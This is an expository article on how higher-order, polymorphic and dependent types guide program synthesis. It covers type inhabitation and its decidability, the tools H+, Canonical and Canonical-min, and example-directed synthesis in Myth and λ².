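# Higher-Order Types in Program Synthesis: How They Affect the Generalisation and Safety of Learned Programs

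## Types, higher-order functions and learned programs

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification of what it should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a few input-output pairs, a type, or an English sentence. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the field, traces it from Cordell Green's 1969 work, which treated synthesis as theorem proving, to language models that write code from a description.

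A type system is a set of rules that classifies the expressions of a programming language by the kind of value they produce and rejects combinations that make no sense, such as the sum of a number and a list. In program synthesis, a type system can also determine which programs the synthesiser may return. Higher-order types extend this control to programs that pass functions to other functions and to programs that handle data of any type.

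### Learning a program and fitting weights

A learned program is one that a search procedure or a trained model produces from examples, a description or some other specification. The learner searches its hypothesis space, the set of programs it could return, for one that meets the specification. If the specification is a single example with input [1, 2, 3] and output [2, 3, 4], a learner whose hypothesis space consists of short programs over lists might return "add one to every element".

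Training a neural network can start from the same example, but it produces a table of numbers instead of a program. An engineer chooses a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on the examples, makes those changes, and repeats many times. The method works because any values of the weights give a legal network, and a small change in the weights usually makes a small change in behaviour. Programs lack both properties, since most strings of symbols are not programs, and replacing a single symbol can turn "add one" into "subtract one", with nothing halfway between them. Program learners therefore have to enumerate candidates, rule out whole groups of them, or use a trained model to suggest them. However, a person can read the resulting program, and a type checker can examine it before anyone runs it. A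 type checker can check little in a table of weights, because every entry is a number and any number is allowed.

Language models that write code combine the two kinds of learning. Training fits the model's weights, but the model then produces a program, and type rules apply to that program as to any other.

### Functions as inputs to functions

A function's type specifies what it accepts and what it returns. The function inc, which adds one to an integer, has the type Int → Int. Similarly, even, which tests whether an integer is even, has the type Int → Bool, where Bool is the type of truth values. Programmers write a colon for "has type", as in inc : Int → Int, and [Int] for the type of lists of integers.

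A higher-order function takes a function as input or returns one. The standard examples are map, which applies a given function to every element of a list, and filter, which keeps the elements that pass a given test. For example, map inc [1, 2, 3] is [2, 3, 4], and filter even [1, 2, 3] is [2]. When the input and output lists both contain integers, map has the type (Int → Int) → [Int] → [Int]. The arrow groups to the right, so map takes a function and returns another function that takes a list. This makes map inc a complete program of type [Int] → [Int].

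Functions such as map help a learner because they already contain the loop. A learner given map only has to find the small function to apply to each element, and does not have to work out how to go through the list and stop at the end.

### The three rules of the simply typed lambda calculus

The logician Alonzo Church invented the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. It has variables, function definitions and function applications. The expression λx. M defines the function that takes x and returns M, and M N applies the function M to the input N. Church added types in 1940. *An overview of type theories* (Guallart, 2014) explains that logicians had turned to types after Russell's paradox, the contradiction in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, because a hierarchy of types blocks that kind of self-reference.

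The simply typed lambda calculus starts from basic types, here Int and Bool, and adds a function type A → B for any two types A and B. A context, written Γ, lists the types of the available variables, and Γ ⊢ M : A means that M has type A in that context. Three rules determine which expressions have a type.

| Rule | Given | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Γ contains x : A | Γ ⊢ x : A |
| Abstraction | Γ, x : A ⊢ M : B | Γ ⊢ λx:A. M : A → B |
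| Application | Γ ⊢ M : A → B and Γ ⊢ N : A | Γ ⊢ M N : B |

The application rule matters most in program search. It allows a function to receive an input only if the input has exactly the type the function expects.

The function λf:Int→Int. λx:Int. f (f x) applies another function twice. Its typing derivation has six steps, where Γ stands for the context f : Int → Int, x : Int.

1. Γ ⊢ f : Int → Int, by the variable rule.
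2. Γ ⊢ x : Int, by the variable rule.
3. Γ ⊢ f x : Int, by application to steps 1 and 2.
4. Γ ⊢ f (f x) : Int, by application to steps 1 and 3.
5. f : Int → Int ⊢ λx:Int. f (f x) : Int → Int, by abstraction.
6. ⊢ λf:Int→Int. λx:Int. f (f x) : (Int → Int) → (Int → Int), by abstraction again.

Selinger's *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008) work through the same derivation for an arbitrary type A and point out that each form of expression has exactly one rule. The form of the expression therefore determines which rule a checker applies next as it reads a program from the outside in.

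The type of this function does not determine its behaviour. *Foundations* (2020), a text on the logic behind proof assistants (software that checks mathematical proofs), constructs the function λf. λx. f (succ (succ x)), where succ adds one. This function has the same type, except with natural numbers in place of integers. If f doubles its input and x is 3, applying f twice gives 12, while the function in *Foundations* gives 10. A learner given only the type would have no basis for choosing between the two functions.

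Some expressions have no simple type. In λx. x x, the variable x is both a function and that function's own input, so it would need a type A that equals A → B, and no simple type does. Ruling out self-application excludes expressions such as (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which evaluates to itself forever, and every program in the simply typed calculus halts. However, as Guallart notes, the calculus can no longer express every computable function. Practical typed languages usually add recursion as a separate feature, which again allows programs that never stop.

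### Two senses of "higher-order typing"

Higher-order typing can mean simply that the type system covers functions passed as values. The simply typed lambda calculus already does this, since it treats (Int → Int) → (Int → Int) as an ordinary type.

The phrase can also refer to types that contain variables and quantify over them. The function that returns its input unchanged has type Int → Int, Bool → Bool, and so on for every type. System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds discovered independently in the early 1970s, gives it the single type ∀a. a → a, read as "for every type a, from a to a". A program in System F can take a type as an input, much as it takes a number. The general type of `map` is ∀a. ∀b. (a → b) → [a] → [b], so `map` can apply `inc` to a list of integers, or apply `not` (the function that swaps true and false) to a list of truth values.

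Quantifying over types lets one program work on more kinds of data but leaves fewer programs to choose from. The apply-twice function has the System F type ∀a. (a → a) → a → a. The function from *Foundations* does not, because succ accepts only numbers and a could be any type. Selinger proves that every closed program of the apply-twice type, meaning one that uses only its own inputs, is equivalent to applying its first input to its second some fixed number of times (possibly zero). The type ∀a. a → a → a has only two programs up to equivalence, one returning its first input and one returning its second, while Int → Int → Int has infinitely many, including addition and multiplication. Parametricity, the property that a polymorphic function must behave in the same way at every type, explains these results.

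Three kinds of type go beyond the simple ones. A polymorphic type has a variable that stands for any type, as in ∀a. [a] → [a], the type of a function that reverses a list. A refinement type attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, {v : Int | v > 0} is the type of integers greater than zero, and a division function could require its divisor to have this type. A dependent type can mention values, such as the length of a list. If Vec a n is the type of lists with exactly n elements of type a, a function that joins two lists can have the type Vec a n → Vec a m → Vec a (n + m), and the type checker would reject a version that drops an element. Dependent types can express arbitrary mathematical properties of a program, but a person or a tool then has to prove that those properties hold.

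### Checking, inferring and finding

A type checker checks whether a program with type annotations obeys the typing rules. Type inference finds a type for a program without annotations, if it has one. The inferred type of λx. λy. y x is A → (A → B) → B, for any A and B. The algorithm assigns a variable to each unknown type, collects the equations that the application rule imposes, and solves them. Compilers for languages such as Haskell and ML do this routinely, so programmers don't have to write out the long types that higher-order functions tend to have.

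Synthesis starts from a type and searches for a program that has it, a problem known as type inhabitation. In some cases the type determines every step of the search, as it does for (A → B) → (B → C) → (A → C). The program must take three inputs, x : A → B, y : B → C and z : A, and return a C. Only y returns a C, so the program must apply y to something of type B. Only x returns a B, and x needs an A, which z supplies. The program is therefore λx. λy. λz. y (x z), the composition of the two input functions.

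The procedure gets stuck on (A → C) → C because the one input needs an A to return a C, and nothing provides an A. No closed program of this type exists. Two programs fit A → A → A, and the type gives no basis for choosing between them. Selinger describes the general pattern for System F, where the only choice left once a program is in a standard form is which variable to put at the head of each expression, and that variable's type determines what must follow. With simple types, checking, inference and inhabitation all have algorithms that always finish, but richer type systems can lose this guarantee.

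A search for a program of a given type is also a search for a proof, because under the Curry–Howard correspondence types correspond to propositions and programs to proofs. If each arrow is read as "implies", the type of function composition becomes a valid law of logic: if A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C. The type (A → C) → C, which has no program, becomes a formula that is not valid. Applying a function corresponds to deriving B from "A implies B" and A, and defining a function corresponds to assuming A, deriving B, and concluding that A implies B. The correspondence goes further than a matching of symbols, though Wadler concedes in *Propositions as Types* that it looks at first like a coincidence, "almost a pun". The lecture slides *Propositions as Types* (2015) quote three levels of correspondence from him, the last of which pairs simplifying a proof with running a program.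 The logic is intuitionistic, meaning that a proof that something exists must construct it.

Constructive proofs are useful for synthesis because the construction can be run as a program. Arnania and colleagues give the example of a function that tests whether a number n is less than or equal to every element of a list. The specification states that a correct truth value exists for every n and every list, and the proof is by induction on the list. In the resulting program, the empty-list case returns true, the induction step becomes a recursive call, and the case distinction on whether n exceeds the first element becomes an if-then-else. *Inhabitation in Simply-Typed Lambda-Calculus through a Lambda-Calculus for Proof Search* (2016) uses this correspondence between proofs and programs in the opposite direction, treating the search for programs of a simple type as a search for proofs. Languages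 that use programs as proofs have to restrict recursion, because otherwise a program that loops forever could have any type and would count as a proof of any proposition.

### A count of 25 programs

Suppose a learner has five components: inc : Int → Int, even : Int → Bool, not : Bool → Bool, map and filter. The program it is looking for takes a list xs of type [Int] and must return an [Int]. The learner considers the 5 × 5 = 25 programs of the form f g xs, where f and g are components and may be the same. Each program applies f to g and then applies the result to xs, so the application rule has to hold twice.

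If f is inc, even or not, it takes a number or a truth value, but g is always a function, so these 15 programs are ill-typed. If f is map, all five choices of g pass the first application. However, map not takes a list of truth values, and map map and map filter take lists of functions, so only map inc and map even can be applied to xs, a list of integers. If f is filter, g must return a truth value, which leaves even and not, and not fails because the elements of xs are integers. Three of the 25 programs are therefore well-typed, and two of them, map inc xs and filter even xs, have the goal type. The third, map even xs, returns a list of truth values.

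A learner can start from the goal instead of listing all 25 and checking each one. Only map and filter return a list of integers after two inputs. Map needs a function of type Int → Int, which only inc has, and filter needs one of type Int → Bool, which only even has. This saves more work as programs get longer, because an ill-typed fragment makes every larger program that contains it ill-typed.

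This is evidence that types make search faster, but not yet that they improve generalisation. Suppose the learner ignored types and ran all 25 programs on [1, 2, 3], looking for the output [2, 3, 4], in a language that halts with an error whenever an operation receives the wrong kind of value. The 22 ill-typed programs would stop with an error or return something other than a list of integers, map even xs would return truth values, and filter even xs would return [2]. The learner would still find map inc xs, only later than it would with types. If the sole example instead mapped the empty list to itself, both programs of the goal type, map inc xs and filter even xs, would fit. They disagree on every non-empty list, and the learner could not use types to choose between them.

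Types can improve the final answer only if they reject a program that passes the examples but is wrong on other inputs. For example, some languages treat any nonzero number as true, so `filter inc xs` runs without error and returns `[2, 4]` unchanged. It therefore fits the example `[2, 4] → [2, 4]` as well as `filter even xs` does, but the typing rules would reject it. How often this happens with realistic components and examples is an empirical question.

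### Generalisation, transfer and soundness

A learned program generalises if it behaves correctly on inputs that the learner did not use to find it. A program that always returns [2, 3, 4] has the type [Int] → [Int] and matches the example above, but it does not generalise. Transfer is a property of the learner rather than the program. A learner transfers if what it acquired on earlier tasks, such as a library of useful functions, helps it succeed on new ones.

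Type soundness means that a program the checker accepts never does at run time what its type rules out. *What is type safety?* attributes the usual slogan, that well-typed programs cannot go wrong, to a 1978 paper by Robin Milner. The standard proof shows that each step of evaluation preserves the type, so a program of type Int yields an integer if it finishes. It also shows that a well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step.

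A sound type system can reject harmless programs. Tatlock (2015), in slides for a University of Washington course, calls the course's type system sound because no program it accepts gets stuck, and incomplete because it rejects some programs that would have run without getting stuck. For example, an expression that returns 5 if 1 is less than 2, and the function `even` otherwise, always returns 5, but a simple type checker rejects it because the two branches have different types. A typed hypothesis space may therefore lack the program a learner should find, or contain it only in a longer form.

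The guarantee is also narrower than the slogan suggests. In *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024) call the usual theorem rather weak because it applies only to programs that are well-typed in their entirety, and many programs in supposedly safe languages use features that the checker does not cover. They consider it worse still that the theorem leaves out data abstraction, which lets one part of a program hide its internal data from the rest. Even where the theorem applies in full, it is only as informative as the types. For example, a "sorting" function that returns its input unchanged has the type [Int] → [Int] and never goes wrong in Milner's sense.

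Researchers make three claims about types in program synthesis, and each needs a different kind of evidence. One is that types reduce the computation needed for search. The natural test is to run the same learner on the same tasks with and without types and compare the number of candidates or the time taken.

Another claim is that types make a learned program more likely to be right on new inputs. The intuition is that a smaller hypothesis space contains fewer wrong programs that fit the examples by luck. Sample-complexity bounds make this idea precise, provided the right program is still in the space. Testing the claim requires inputs the learner has not seen. It also requires care with time limits, because a faster search solves more tasks within the limit, and a higher success rate may reflect speed alone.

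The remaining claim is that types guarantee something about what a program can do, whatever procedure or model produced it. This claim requires a proof about the language, which a benchmark score cannot replace. The guarantee covers only the properties that the types express, and it holds only if the trusted base, which includes components such as the checker and the runtime, is correct.

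## Finding a program from its type alone: H+ and Canonical

When a programmer supplies only a type, program synthesis becomes type inhabitation, and any program of that type counts as a solution. A more expressive type system lets the programmer state more of what the program should do, but it also makes the search harder, and beyond a certain point no search procedure is guaranteed to finish.

H+ and Canonical represent different points on this trade-off. *Program Synthesis by Type-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Guo, James and colleagues, 2019) presents H+, which combines functions from Haskell libraries into a program of a requested type. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (Norman and Avigad, 2025) presents Canonical, which searches for programs and proofs in Lean, a proof assistant based on dependent types. *Implementing Dependent Type Theory Inhabitation and Unification*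 (Norman and Avigad, 2026) reduces the method to a 185-line program, Canonical-min.

### What an algorithm can decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Aspects of Type-Based Program Synthesis* (Dudenhefner, 2019) tabulates the complexity of inhabitation for a range of type systems. For simple types, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. It is also decidable whether a simple type has finitely many programs in fully simplified form. *Inhabitation in Simply-Typed Lambda-Calculus through a Lambda-Calculus for Proof Search* proves this lesser-known result again by its own method.

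Hindley–Milner polymorphism, the basis of type inference in Haskell and ML, allows type variables but quantifies them only at the outside of a type. Luis Damas proved that its inference algorithm finds the most general type of any program that has one. Harry Mairson showed in 1990 that inference takes exponential time in the worst case, although ordinary programs rarely come near it. System F allows quantifiers anywhere in a type, which makes both type inference and inhabitation undecidable. *Typability and Type Inference in Atomic Polymorphism* (2021) cites the result for inference on programs without annotations, and *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism* (2021) goes through the argument for inhabitation.

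| Type system | Problem | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple types | Checking | Decidable | Selinger |
| Simple types | Inference | Decidable | Selinger |
| Simple types | Inhabitation | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Dudenhefner |
| Hindley–Milner | Checking and inference | Decidable, exponential time in the worst case | Damas; Mairson |
| Hindley–Milner | Inhabitation, no library | Same as for simple types | Dudenhefner |
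| Hindley–Milner | Inhabitation, polymorphic library | Undecidable | Guo and colleagues |
| System F | Checking, with annotations | Decidable | Selinger |
| System F | Checking and inference, no annotations | Undecidable | *Typability and Type Inference in Atomic Polymorphism* |
| System F | Inhabitation | Undecidable | *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism* |
| Dependent types | Checking, with annotations | Decidable if every well-typed program halts, but with no useful time limit | Norman and Avigad (2026) |
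| Dependent types | Inference | Undecidable in general, since it involves solving equations between programs | Norman and Avigad (2026) |
| Dependent types | Inhabitation | Undecidable | Norman and Avigad (2025) |

### Why finding a program is harder than checking one

A type checker starts with a complete program. Each typing rule splits an expression into smaller ones, so checking ends when it reaches the variables. With dependent types, the checker may also have to evaluate parts of two types to see whether they agree, but this evaluation terminates if every well-typed program halts.

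A search uses the same rules in reverse. To build a program of type B by application, it must choose a type A, then find a program of type A → B and a program of type A. The goal B does not determine A. With simple types, there are still only finitely many choices, because every intermediate type in a fully simplified program is part of the goal or of a type in the context. The search can abandon a branch when the same goal recurs.

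Polymorphic components remove this limit. Haskell's `head`, which returns the first element of a list, has the type `∀α. [α] → α`. To obtain a value of type `a`, the search can look for one of type `[a]`, then `[[a]]`, and so on, without repeating a goal.

Types that grow in this way can encode arbitrary computations. Guo and colleagues prove undecidability by a reduction from Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a set of dominoes, each with one string above another, and the question is whether some row of dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and the bottom. No algorithm answers this for every set. One way to turn dominoes into components is to use nested types as strings, so that A (B (A E)) spells "aba", with E marking the end. Take a domino with "a" above "ab" and another with "ba" above "a". Three of the components for this set are:

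- start : P (B (A E)) (A E), a row that contains only the "ba" domino
- add : ∀α. ∀β. P α β → P (A α) (A (B β)), which places the "a" domino in front of a row
- finish : ∀α. P α α → Goal, which requires the two strings to be equal

The program finish (add start) has the type Goal, because both strings in add start spell "aba". A checker confirms this in a few steps. But an algorithm that could always decide whether Goal has a program would also solve Post's problem. The search is still semi-decidable, because a tool that lists all programs in order of size will eventually reach a solution if there is one. If there is none, the tool may run forever.

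### Bounding the search

In combinatory logic, which builds programs only by applying named components to one another, the difficulty of inhabitation depends on the component set. Two standard components, S and K, can express every function of the lambda calculus, and Dudenhefner lists inhabitation for simple types over this fixed set as PSPACE-complete. If the component set is part of the input, as when a tool searches a software library, the problem becomes undecidable even for simple types, because the search may replace the variables in a component's type with types of any size.

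In *Mixin Composition Synthesis Based on Intersection Types*, Bessai, Chen and colleagues (2017) trace this result to a 1949 theorem by Linial and Post, who showed that some systems of propositional axioms have no decision procedure. Singletary extended the theorem in 1974 to systems that use only implication. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, the axioms are the types of the components.

*Using Inhabitation in Bounded Combinatory Logic with Intersection Types for Composition Synthesis* (Düdder, Garbe and colleagues, 2013) restores decidability by limiting which types can replace a type variable. It uses intersection types, which allow one component to have several types at once. If component types contain no variables, inhabitation is complete for exponential time. If variables can stand for types of nesting depth at most k, the problem is complete for (k + 2)-fold exponential time,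 so even k = 0 requires doubly exponential time in the worst case. The limit makes the problem decidable because the input mentions only finitely many basic types, and these yield only finitely many distinct types of a given depth, so each component has finitely many versions. A tool can also raise k step by step, as Bessai and colleagues point out, but this again gives only a semi-decision procedure.

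Restrictions on System F that look similar can differ in whether they make inhabitation decidable. *Eigenvariables, bracketing and the decidability of positive minimal predicate logic* (2023) proves that inhabitation is decidable for the positive types, where the search never has to choose a type to substitute for a variable. *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism* shows that inhabitation remains undecidable under a weaker restriction, which allows substitution but only of type variables.

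A limit on program length also guarantees that a search ends, since a finite library yields finitely many programs of a given length. H+ uses such a limit in practice. If the search finds no program, this shows only that none exists within the limit.

### H+: a finite graph for infinitely many types

H+ builds on SyPet, a synthesis tool for Java that represents a library as a graph. Each type is a place, each function is a transition between places, and each available value is a token in the place for its type. A function call removes one token for each argument and adds one for the result. A program corresponds to a sequence of calls that begins with a token for each input and ends with a single token in the place for the output type.

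In Haskell this graph would be infinite. Int and the list constructor alone produce the types Int, [Int], Int, and so on. Limiting the set of types helps little, because the pairing function, of type α → β → (α, β), needs a separate transition for every pair of types in the graph.

Guo and colleagues therefore use abstract types, each of which stands for a set of types. The abstract type τ stands for every type, and [τ] for every list type. A finite set of abstract types gives a finite graph, and every well-typed program still has a path in it. Some ill-typed programs do too, because merging them hides differences between types. H+ uses a constraint solver to find the shortest path, type-checks the program it represents, and uses any type error to make the graph more detailed. When the graph has no path, H+ has proved that no program exists.

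Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a default value and a list of optional values, and returns the first value present or else the default. In Haskell, Maybe a is the type of an optional a, so the query is a → [Maybe a] → a. Let x1 and x2 be the two inputs, and let the library contain three functions:

- `fromMaybe` : α → Maybe α → α returns the optional value, or the default if the value is absent
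- `catMaybes` : [Maybe α] → [α] keeps only the values that are present
- `listToMaybe` : [α] → Maybe α returns the first element, if there is one

H+ starts in this example with the single place τ and needs three rounds.

1. The shortest path uses `fromMaybe` alone. It represents two programs, `fromMaybe x1 x2` and `fromMaybe x2 x1`, and both are ill-typed. In `fromMaybe x1 x2`, the second argument has the type [Maybe a], but the function needs an optional value. H+ makes this type as general as it can while preserving the error. Any list would fail in that position, so it adds [τ]. The error in `fromMaybe x2 x1` adds a. The new graph also excludes other programs that pass a list as the second argument, such as `fromMaybe x1 (catMaybes x2)`.

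2. The shortest path now gives `fromMaybe x1 (listToMaybe x2)`. Here `listToMaybe x2` has the type Maybe (Maybe a), while the default x1 calls for Maybe a. H+ can generalise the offending type to Maybe (Maybe τ), and the type of x2 to [Maybe τ]. It cannot generalise x2 further to [τ], because `listToMaybe` would then return Maybe τ, which might be the right type. It adds Maybe (Maybe τ) and [Maybe τ] to the graph.

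3. The shortest path gives `fromMaybe x1 (listToMaybe (catMaybes x2))`. This program passes the type checker, and H+ returns it.

After an error, H+ adds a set of types just detailed enough to reject the program. Guo and colleagues call this set a proof of untypeability. Each proof tends to exclude many programs that fail for a similar reason, so H+ does not have to generate and check them one by one.

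H+ handles higher-order functions in the same graph by treating a function type as a data type with two parameters and adding selected library functions as values that a program can pass as arguments. The query `(a → a) → a → Int → a` is meant to find a program that applies a function g to x n times. H+ finds `foldr ($) x (replicate n g)`, which makes a list of n copies of g and applies them to x one after another. H+ does not define new functions inside a program, so every function it passes must come from the library or the inputs. In theory, components such as S and K fully make up for this restriction, but adding every function as a value makes the search too slow in practice.

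### How well H+ searches

Guo and colleagues tested H+ on 44 queries, using 291 components from 12 Haskell modules. They collected the queries from the logs of the Haskell search engine Hoogle, from Stack Overflow and from their own experience. Each variant of the tool had 60 seconds per query.

| Variant | Queries solved (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Every type constructor instantiated to depth one, no abstraction | 0 |
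| Fixed abstraction based on the query, no refinement | 37 |
| Refinement starting from τ | 35 |
| Refinement starting from the types in the query | 34 |
| Refinement up to ten abstract types, then enumeration | 43 |

The version without abstraction spent the full minute building its graph. Unlimited refinement did slightly worse than no refinement, because after several rounds the graph became too large for the constraint solver. The best variant stopped refining at ten abstract types and found its first solution in a median of 1.4 seconds. Its advantage was largest on queries that needed at least four function calls, where it solved six of seven and the fixed abstraction solved two.

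These numbers are good evidence that abstraction makes search over polymorphic types practical, but weaker evidence of how often H+ would help a programmer. Guo and colleagues kept only queries that their component set could answer, which left 24 of the 180 valid popular queries from Hoogle. They also chose the limit of ten after trying four values on the same 44 queries.

A well-typed program is not necessarily useful. The researchers asked for up to five programs per query and judged by hand which ones a programmer might want. They counted 66 of 179 programs (37%) as interesting, and 32 of the 44 queries had at least one. H+ requires a program to use every input, on the assumption that a programmer would not list an unused one. When they dropped this rule, the share of interesting programs fell to 13%. The rule makes the problem harder in theory, since Dudenhefner lists inhabitation with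 this requirement as complete for doubly exponential time even for simple types. A program can also mention an input without needing it. For example, `fst (x1, x2)` mentions both inputs but returns the first, so H+ uses an analysis from the Haskell compiler to discard such programs.

### Canonical: search with dependent types

Because programs in Lean can serve as proofs, a tool that finds a program of a given type is also a theorem prover. Canonical starts with a single hole of the goal type. It fills the hole with a variable or component from the context, creates a new hole for each argument, and continues until no holes remain. If a choice leads to a type error, Canonical goes back and tries another.

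Dependent types complicate this process because the type of one hole can depend on the contents of another. Suppose the goal is a number n together with a proof that n = 1000. Canonical can fill in the proof first. The standard proof of an equation, reflexivity, states that a value equals itself, so it fits only if n is 1000, and this type constraint determines the number without any search. A search that filled the holes from left to right would instead try one number after another and look for a proof each time.

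Norman and Avigad order the search by an estimate of how hard each partial program will be to complete. The estimate multiplies the number of options at each choice already made by the expected work for each remaining hole. Canonical searches up to a limit on this estimate, then restarts with a limit that covers about twice as many steps.

In the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial about elementary properties of the natural numbers, Canonical proved 62 of the 74 distinct statements, or 84%. Duper, an automatic prover with special support for equations, proved 45, and Aesop, which searches over Lean's built-in proof steps, proved 27. Canonical's 62 proofs took 51 seconds in total, and only nine took longer than a second. On those nine, it tried an average of 23 million choices per second, and type constraints immediately ruled out about 91% of them.

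Norman and Avigad selected the earlier theorems needed for each problem by hand and gave them to all three tools, so the comparison does not test how well the tools find relevant facts in a large library. They attribute most of the gap to induction, which Aesop and Duper do not attempt. Canonical does worse on problems that take many small rewriting steps. For example, it failed to prove that two sums of the same eight numbers in different orders are equal, while Duper proved it.

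### From type checker to solver

Canonical-min is a simple example of how checking a program connects to finding one. Norman and Avigad run an ordinary type checker for dependent types on a program that still contains holes. When the checker needs the contents of a hole, it stores the rest of that check as a constraint on the hole and continues elsewhere in the program. The search then fills the hole with each possible variable in turn and resumes the stored check. It discards the variable if the check fails, and the check pauses again if it reaches another hole. In the example with n = 1000, the stored check is the comparison of n with 1000, which resumes once the search tries a value for n. When no holes remain and no check has failed, the type checker has checked the whole program.

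Norman and Avigad describe Canonical-min as sound and complete. Sound means that every program it returns has the requested type, and complete means that it will find such a program if one exists, given enough time and memory. Neither property conflicts with undecidability, because neither requires the search to stop when no program exists. So if the search is still running after an hour, the user cannot tell whether the type is empty or the program is long and needs more time to find.

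Their argument for both properties is informal. The search returns a program only after the checker has finished, and it tries every possible choice at gradually increasing limits. They leave a machine-checked proof to future work. The full Canonical tool falls short of both properties in places. It ignores Lean's universe hierarchy, which blocks paradoxes of self-reference, although Lean's own checker must still accept any proof Canonical proposes. By default, Canonical also skips some uses of recursion to keep the search manageable, so it missed several short proofs in the Natural Number Game.

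To test Canonical-min, Norman and Avigad compiled DTTBench, a set of 31 problems from Lean's standard library and its mathematics library, Mathlib. Canonical-min solved all 31 within the 60-second limit. Three existing tools for dependent types, Twelf, sauto and mimer, solved eight, six and two. In most cases these tools gave up before the time limit, because they solve only a restricted class of equations between programs and the intended solution lay outside their search space. The result reflects which programs each tool can reach more than how fast it searches. The benchmark also somewhat favours Canonical-min, because its designers chose problems that need only the basic evaluation rule for applying a function, the only evaluation rule Canonical-min supports.

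### Many programs, one type

Any program of the right type proves a theorem, because the type states everything the proof has to establish. In most programming tasks, however, the type doesn't fully specify the intended program. Guo and colleagues report that for the query a → [a], Djinn, an earlier tool based on proof search, produces a function that always returns the empty list. H+ finds the intended program for the query about optional values when it searches the full library, but lists it 18th. The same ambiguity arises with Canonical. When Norman and Avigad asked it for functions from a group to itself that preserve the group operation, it returned both the function that leaves every element unchanged and the function that sends every element to the identity.

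Polymorphic types narrow the choice of programs. For a function that looks up a key in a list of key-value pairs, H+ ranks the intended program first if the query allows keys of any type that supports an equality test. If the query fixes the keys as integers, H+ returns a series of irrelevant programs, including one that treats the key as a position in the list. Dependent types can narrow the choice further. Given a type that requires the output to be as long as the two input lists combined, Canonical synthesised a function that joins them. The type does not fix the order of the elements, so a program that reversed the first list before joining would also satisfy it.

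A type can express more of the programmer's intention if someone adds that information to it. In an example from Düdder and colleagues, a tracking service has several functions that return a real number, and ordinary types cannot distinguish a temperature from a distance. With added labels such as Cartesian, Polar and Radius, a request for a Radius has exactly one solution, which reads the current position, converts it to polar coordinates and returns the distance from the origin. If the library also contains the coordinates of the origin, the radius of that fixed point becomes a second solution, and the labels need a further distinction to separate the two. Düdder and colleagues note that a suitable library and goal type can single out any given program. However, writing types that precise may be as much work as writing the program.

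Refinement types offer a more systematic way to add such detail. Alternatively, the user can keep the type simple and supply other evidence, such as an input-output example. For the query a → [a], a single example that maps 3 to [3] rules out the function that always returns the empty list.

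## Combining types with a few examples: Myth, λ² and polymorphism

Myth and λ², two synthesis tools from 2015, use types to organise the search for a program that fits a few input-output examples. A Myth user states the program's type, while λ² infers it from the examples.

Peter-Michael Osera and Steve Zdancewic built Myth at the University of Pennsylvania. Osera's *Program Synthesis With Types* (2015) sets out the theory behind it. Frankle's *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) describes the approach as theorem proving supplemented by examples.

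### Typing rules as search rules

Osera (2019) describes synthesis as taking a type as input and producing a program as output. The abstraction rule then becomes a search step. For a goal A → B, the synthesiser writes λx, adds x : A to the context and continues with the goal B. The variable rule lets it finish a goal with any variable of the right type. Pattern matching splits a list into two cases (the empty list, or a first element h followed by a remaining list t) and creates a new goal for each. The application rule gives the least guidance because it leaves the input type open.

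Osera derives map by following its type, (a → b) → [a] → [b]. The goal is a function type, so the program takes a function f and a list l. Its body must have type [b], and the only available value of that type is the empty list. Matching on l gives a first element x of type a and a remaining list. Now f x has type b, and a recursive call on the remaining list has type [b], so the program can join the two. The type guides each step but does not determine all of them, since a function that always returns the empty list has the same type as map.

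### One spelling per program

The expressions inc, λx. inc x, (λf. f) inc and λx. (λy. inc y) x all add one to a number. A search that treats them as separate candidates repeats work, and the repetition multiplies inside larger programs.

Myth therefore generates only normal forms. In a normal form, no function definition is applied directly to an input, because evaluating that application would give a simpler program. This excludes (λf. f) inc and λx. (λy. inc y) x. A normal form also writes every function as a definition, so Myth generates λx. inc x rather than inc on its own.

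The grammar of the search can enforce the first condition. *Learning in System F* (Velez-Ginorio and Amin, 2018) allows only a variable, or a variable already applied to some inputs, in function position, so the search never builds the duplicates. *Example-Directed Synthesis* (Frankle, Osera and colleagues, 2016) says that normal forms can cut the search space by orders of magnitude. It relaxes the second condition when choosing a function's inputs, because inc is shorter than λx. inc x and the search reaches it sooner.

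Normal forms do not remove duplicates such as x + 0 and x, whose equivalence depends on facts about particular operations. λ² removes some of these using rewrite rules that replace a candidate with a simpler equivalent.

### Pushing examples into an unfinished program

Myth works out what the examples require of each unfinished part of a program, or hole, and abandons a partial program if no expression could meet those requirements. This uses the examples earlier than the simplest method, which is to generate complete programs and run each one.

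Frankle and colleagues, whose tool builds on Myth, show the process for a function that returns the length of a list, using the examples [] → 0, [1] → 1 and [2, 1] → 2. A natural number is either 0 or S n, the successor of n. The symbol □ marks a hole.

| Choice | Program so far | What the holes must return |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | A function that fits all three examples |
| Take an input | λx. □ | 0 if x is []; 1 if x is [1]; 2 if x is [2, 1] |
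| Match on x | λx. if x is empty, □₁; otherwise □₂ | □₁: 0. □₂: 1 if h = 1 and t = []; 2 if h = 2 and t = [1] |
| Fill □₁ with 0 and □₂ with S □₃ | λx. if x is empty, 0; otherwise S □₃ | □₃: 0 if t = []; 1 if t = [1] |
| Fill □₃ with length t | λx. if x is empty, 0; otherwise S (length t) | Nothing remains |

Each example assigns its own values to the variables, and one program must work under all the assignments. The match sends each example to the branch it would reach at run time. In the non-empty branch, both required outputs are at least 1, so the search can write S and subtract one from each.

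For the recursive call, the tool looks up length [] and length [1] in the original examples, which works only because the user included them. Both tools require the set of examples to be trace complete, meaning that it contains an example for every recursive call that its other examples lead to. This is a burden on the user, who has to anticipate how the program will recurse. The tools also restrict recursive calls to smaller pieces of the input, so every program they return halts.

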